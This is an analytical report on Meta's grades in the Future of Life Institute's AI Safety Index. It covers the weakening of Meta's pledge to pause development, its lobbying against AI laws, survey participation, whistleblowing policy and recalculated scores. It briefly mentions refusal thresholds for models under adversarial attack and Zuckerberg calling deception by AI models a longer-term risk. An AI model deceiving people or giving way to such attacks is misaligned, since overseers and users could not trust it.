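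The chemical and biological section is less precise, because Meta gives no score at which a model's knowledge becomes high risk. Meta does give an example of how well safeguards should work. On one biology test, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under adversarial attack. A model could therefore meet that criterion while responding unsafely to up to 60% of requests under attack. Meta calls the figures illustrative, says it may raise them and also requires other evidence, but they support the reviewers' concern.

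Meta added a risk area, but the criticism about scope is still fair in one respect. Meta kept the four tests for including a risk and acknowledged that they exclude some catastrophic harms, such as those that unfold gradually. Meta says it handles these harms through other processes.

The reviewers were also right about the board, which oversees product and regulatory compliance but has no stated role in approving a model. The people responsible for decisions now have titles, which answers one of the 2025 complaints, but still no independent party checks their decisions. Meta's internal governance staff review its risk management periodically, but FLI recommended that the company set up audits of the framework.

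### Did Meta weaken its pledge to pause?

The Future of Life Institute reported that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to unacceptable danger. Meta's two texts mostly support this finding, though part of the change went in the other direction.

| Critical level | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
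| Label | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| What puts a model there | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Immediate response | Pause development and investigate | Continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
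| Condition for continuing | Meta has identified adequate mitigations, or found other barriers to the catastrophe | Meta has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

Meta retreated most clearly from its promise to stop development. In the introduction to the 2025 framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development." In the 2026 introduction, Meta kept the first half of that sentence but promised only to apply the measures in its table of risk levels, which no longer includes a requirement to stop.

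Other parts of the new policy are stricter. A model can now reach the critical level without being essential to a threat scenario. Meta must also put safeguards in place and confirm that they work, whereas before it only had to identify them. Development of a critical model could in effect pause, because Meta says the security the model needs would let too few people work with it for active development to continue.

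Reviewers criticized Anthropic and OpenAI for making their pledges depend on what competitors do. One complaint in the report extends to "all the developers," but Meta's rules for critical models contain no such condition.

The 2025 wording committed Meta to pausing while it investigated any model that appeared to cross the critical threshold, a simple promise that outsiders could hold it to. The 2026 wording lets Meta continue if it judges the risks acceptable, even though it has an interest in finishing the model.

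## How did Meta's public stance, governance and response to the index affect its grades?

Meta's public stance hurt its grades most in 2024, when it scored zero for transparency and communication. Without that domain, its overall grade would have been a D- instead of an F. In Winter 2025 Meta scored 0.85 for information sharing, the lowest of the eight companies. That score lowered its rank by two places but didn't change its overall grade of D. Its governance grades were also low, partly because of how it treated critics.

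### Why Meta scored zero in 2024

The Future of Life Institute's 2024 rubric for this domain dealt mainly with attitudes to regulation and risk. A D meant a company opposed safety regulation and did not acknowledge catastrophic risks. An F meant it tried to block regulation and disparaged concerns about those risks. Neither description covered how much information the company published.

Reviewers objected to lobbying by Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to FLI, Meta stood out for its leaders' "repeated dismissal and disparagement" of concerns about extreme risks. It was also the only US company in the index with no leader who signed the Center for AI Safety's open letter on the risk of extinction from AI.

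#### What Meta's leaders said

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the harshest comments, calling fears about AI and human survival "preposterously ridiculous." According to the index's Winter 2025 edition, he thought superintelligence was not worth worrying about until researchers had at least a rough idea of how to build a machine smarter than a house cat. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the debate to a "moral panic."

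Mark Zuckerberg was less dismissive. In a 2024 podcast interview that FLI quoted, he said the focus on bioweapons "makes a lot of sense." He worried more about an untrustworthy government or company controlling very powerful AI than about the AI itself. He described deception by AI models as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks," and said Meta concentrated on the risks it could already see.

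LeCun's argument became harder for Meta to use in July 2025, when Zuckerberg set out his plans for superintelligence, because a technology close enough to justify large investments is also close enough to justify work on its dangers. FLI's Winter 2025 index found that Meta and its leaders still rarely addressed extreme risks. The next edition was the first to report that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a leadership reshuffle.

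### Lobbying and the EU code

In Winter 2025, reviewers again cited the leaders' statements, along with what FLI called "aggressive lobbying" against AI laws. FLI's evidence covered four campaigns:

- EU AI Act: in 2022 and 2023, Meta opposed strict obligations for general-purpose models and sought exemptions for open-source systems, a label it applies to its own Llama models.
- California's SB 1047: in 2024, Meta argued that the bill's safety requirements, especially on risk assessments before release and licensing, were too broad and could hinder innovation.
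- New York's RAISE Act: in 2025, three groups affiliated with Meta opposed the bill: Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.
- Federal preemption: in 2025, Meta supported a federal override of state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would make compliance difficult and slow innovation.

The evidence on the RAISE Act is the weakest, because such groups speak for many members and FLI cited no statement by Meta itself. FLI also found no public position from Meta on California's SB 53, a later law that requires AI companies to be more transparent.

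Meta also declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but signing it lets companies show that they comply with the AI Act until formal standards are ready, in August 2027 or later. Meta was the only one of the eight companies to refuse outright. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the whole code, xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, and the three Chinese companies took no public position. FLI recorded the refusal but not Meta's reasons for it.

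Lobbying alone cannot explain Meta's score of 0.85, because OpenAI and Google had also lobbied against SB 1047 and parts of the EU AI Act but scored 3.00 and 2.28. Unlike Meta, both had signed the code, answered FLI's survey and submitted a safety report under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme. OpenAI had also published a detailed specification of how its models should behave.

It counted in Meta's favor that it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul and joined an industry agreement to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. Meta also published quarterly reports on abuse of its social media platforms, but FLI found no equivalent for its frontier models and no commitment to tell governments about serious AI incidents.

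### How Meta responded to FLI

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute sent companies an 85-question survey on topics from cybersecurity to existential safety. Meta, like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred the institute to material it had already published instead of answering the questions. OpenAI declined to cooperate, while xAI and Zhipu AI answered.

#### Did FLI penalize Meta in 2024?

FLI probably deducted a full grade point from Meta's score for transparency and communication, but it never said which companies it penalized, and it described the rule in two ways. In the main report, FLI wrote that companies that "chose not to engage with the survey" lost one grade step. It told reviewers it would deduct one grade point from companies that "refused to send back our survey." The first wording clearly covers Meta, but the second might cover only OpenAI.

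The penalty was probably the same size in both versions. FLI also described its abandoned bonus for smaller companies as both a third of a grade step and a third of a point, which suggests that it used the two terms interchangeably.

Anthropic's score is the best evidence that companies received the penalty if they only pointed to public material. Reviewers praised both Anthropic and xAI for how they communicated about risk, and Anthropic had published much more about its safety tests. Yet Anthropic scored 1.63 and xAI scored 2.23. A one-point deduction would explain Anthropic's lower score, because without it Anthropic would have scored 2.63.

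If FLI treated Meta the same way, some reviewers may have given Meta more than an F despite its final score of zero. Their average could have been as high as 1.0, a D, before the penalty lowered it. Adding back a full point would raise Meta's overall score from 0.65 to about 0.82, a D- and ahead of xAI's 0.75. That is the largest effect the penalty could have had, and the actual effect may have been much smaller.

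#### From no reply to an answer

Meta did not answer the Winter 2025 survey, which FLI sent on October 13 with a deadline of October 31. Neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Answering counted toward information sharing and could also affect other domains. For example, Google DeepMind had not published its whistleblowing policy, but FLI rated the policy the best of the eight after the company gave details in the survey.

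Meta did answer the Future of Life Institute's 35 questions in 2026, when five of the nine companies took part. The questions covered whistleblowing, outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. The answers gave reviewers more information, but important gaps remained. The institute reported that only OpenAI had disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use of its models. That disclosure matters because a company's staff may use a model widely before any outsider has tested it.

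Meta's grade for information sharing rose from a D- to a D+. Reviewers still described a "weak disclosure record," and Meta still published neither its system prompts nor a specification of its models' intended behavior. The improvement therefore seems to come more from Meta's survey response and change in tone than from new public information about its models.

### Governance and the treatment of critics

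Meta's governance makes Zuckerberg's views unusually important. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported in 2024 that he controlled 61.1% of shareholder votes, and that proposals to change the voting structure had failed every year since 2014. Most board members were independent, but they had no stated mandate to put safety ahead of profit. FLI found no information about an internal body that reviewed decisions on advanced AI models. Meta's Oversight Board seemed to deal only with social media policies.

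Meta scored 0.80 for governance that year. Reviewers also thought its open releases had undermined accountability by enabling misuse. FLI's evidence included papers showing that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama for military purposes. This violated Meta's terms of use, which Meta could do little to enforce once it had published the weights.

#### Whistleblowing policy

Employees may be the first to notice that a model is dangerous or that their company is ignoring its own safety rules. In Winter 2025, Meta had no public whistleblowing policy. Its code of conduct mentioned a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy," but FLI could not find it. The code did describe ways to report concerns, including a hotline run by an outside company, and said Meta did not tolerate retaliation.

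FLI scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups, using public documents and survey answers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report, and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Investigation of reports | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Checks on the reporting system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
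| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

Meta's reporting channels were about as good as the leaders'. The main gaps were in protection for people who used the channels and in coverage of AI safety. For example, FLI found no promise to protect employees who reported violations of Meta's safety framework. FLI gave no points where it had no information, so Meta may have had protections it did not disclose.

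Meta received one of its zeros for not stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop someone from raising safety concerns. Anthropic scored 10 on this item, and OpenAI and Google each scored 7.

#### The Wynn-Williams case

The Future of Life Institute said the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy had become "reasonable" by Summer 2026. But reviewers thought Meta had undermined the policy by "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and suppressing dissent in other cases.

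The agreement appears to be the one signed by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote an exposé of the company. Meta obtained an order barring her from disparaging the company. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute cited Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, who said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke the order. Haigh accused Meta of trying to "silence and punish" her. Meta replied that Wynn-Williams had signed the agreement voluntarily and had to abide by it.

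Wynn-Williams worked on public policy rather than AI development, so her case is only indirect evidence of how Meta would treat an AI researcher who reported a dangerous model. It is still relevant because employees deciding whether to speak up will consider what happened to other critics. Meta did not make clear in its reply whether it would enforce a similar agreement against someone who raised a safety concern. By contrast, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024.

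Meta had faced criticism over such agreements before. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 evidence included a finding by US labor authorities that Meta's severance terms unlawfully restricted workers' rights. Meta disagreed with the ruling.

Meta's governance grade rose to a D+ in 2026, although only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies. FLI reported that Meta and Google DeepMind had shared details through the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Part of Meta's improvement may therefore reflect better disclosure to FLI rather than stronger protection for employees.

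### Do the grades reward agreement with FLI?

Meta could object that this part of the index measures whether a company shares the policy views that FLI campaigns for. The objection is strongest for 2024. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index checks 100 items of disclosure, and Meta met 60, the most of the four companies with results. Anthropic met 51, OpenAI 49 and Google 47. Meta's result was for Llama 2, an older model, but it had also published safety test results for Llama 3.

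The Future of Life Institute found no published safety evaluations from xAI. Yet xAI received the highest score in the domain, 2.23, while Meta received zero. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had supported SB 1047 and often warned about extreme risks, and xAI had answered the survey.

A similar contrast in Winter 2025 shows that secrecy alone does not explain Meta's low score. DeepSeek scored 1.74, about twice as much as Meta, even though it had not published its system prompts or a behavior specification, signed the Seoul commitments, or answered the survey. FLI noted that Chinese law required DeepSeek to report some incidents, that the company had helped draft a national AI standard, and that one of its researchers had warned publicly about AI's effects on society.

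#### Meta's scores without this domain

FLI does not publish overall scores that leave out information sharing, but its domain scores make them easy to calculate. For 2024, the averages of the other five domains are:

Meta: (1.50 + 1.18 + 0.35 + 0.17 + 0.80) ÷ 5 = 4.00 ÷ 5 = 0.80

xAI: (0 + 1.00 + 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.57) ÷ 5 = 2.27 ÷ 5 = 0.45

Meta would have been fifth of six, with a D- instead of an F. For Winter 2025, the same calculation gives:

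Meta: (1.18 + 1.33 + 1.62 + 0.33 + 1.28) ÷ 5 = 5.74 ÷ 5 = 1.15

xAI: (1.18 + 0.57 + 1.50 + 0.40 + 1.20) ÷ 5 = 4.85 ÷ 5 = 0.97

| Winter 2025 | Published score | Score without information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Without the information sharing domain, Meta would have been fourth instead of sixth, mostly because its closest rivals would have lost points. It would still have had a D and been far behind the three leaders. In Summer 2026, leaving out the domain would have made little difference, because Meta's D+ for information sharing was in line with its overall grade.

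#### Why disclosure and lobbying might still count

Disclosure is part of safety because outsiders cannot check a company's claims without it. Incident reports also let other developers learn from a failure before they repeat it. Disclosure has these benefits whether or not one agrees with FLI about extinction or superintelligence.

Lobbying can affect safety too, since laws bind a whole industry and are harder for a company to drop than a voluntary promise. Meta opposed SB 1047 partly because the bill required risk assessments before release, and weak risk assessment was one of the main reasons for Meta's low grades. Leaving lobbying out of an index would exclude a company's efforts to keep such safeguards optional.

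But a company can support safety and still oppose a particular bill because it is badly designed. Anthropic also objected to parts of SB 1047 and lobbied for changes that, in the Future of Life Institute's view, watered it down, then cautiously supported the amended bill. A fair grade would consider whether a company's objections were sound and whether it proposed a workable alternative. FLI's evidence summarizes Meta's arguments too briefly for reviewers to judge that.

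Support for FLI's proposed ban on superintelligence is the hardest indicator to defend, because a company could reject a ban and still test its models carefully and report its failures. But this indicator probably did little to lower Meta's rank. In Winter 2025, FLI found that Z.ai's chief executive was the only leader from the eight companies who had signed in support of the ban.
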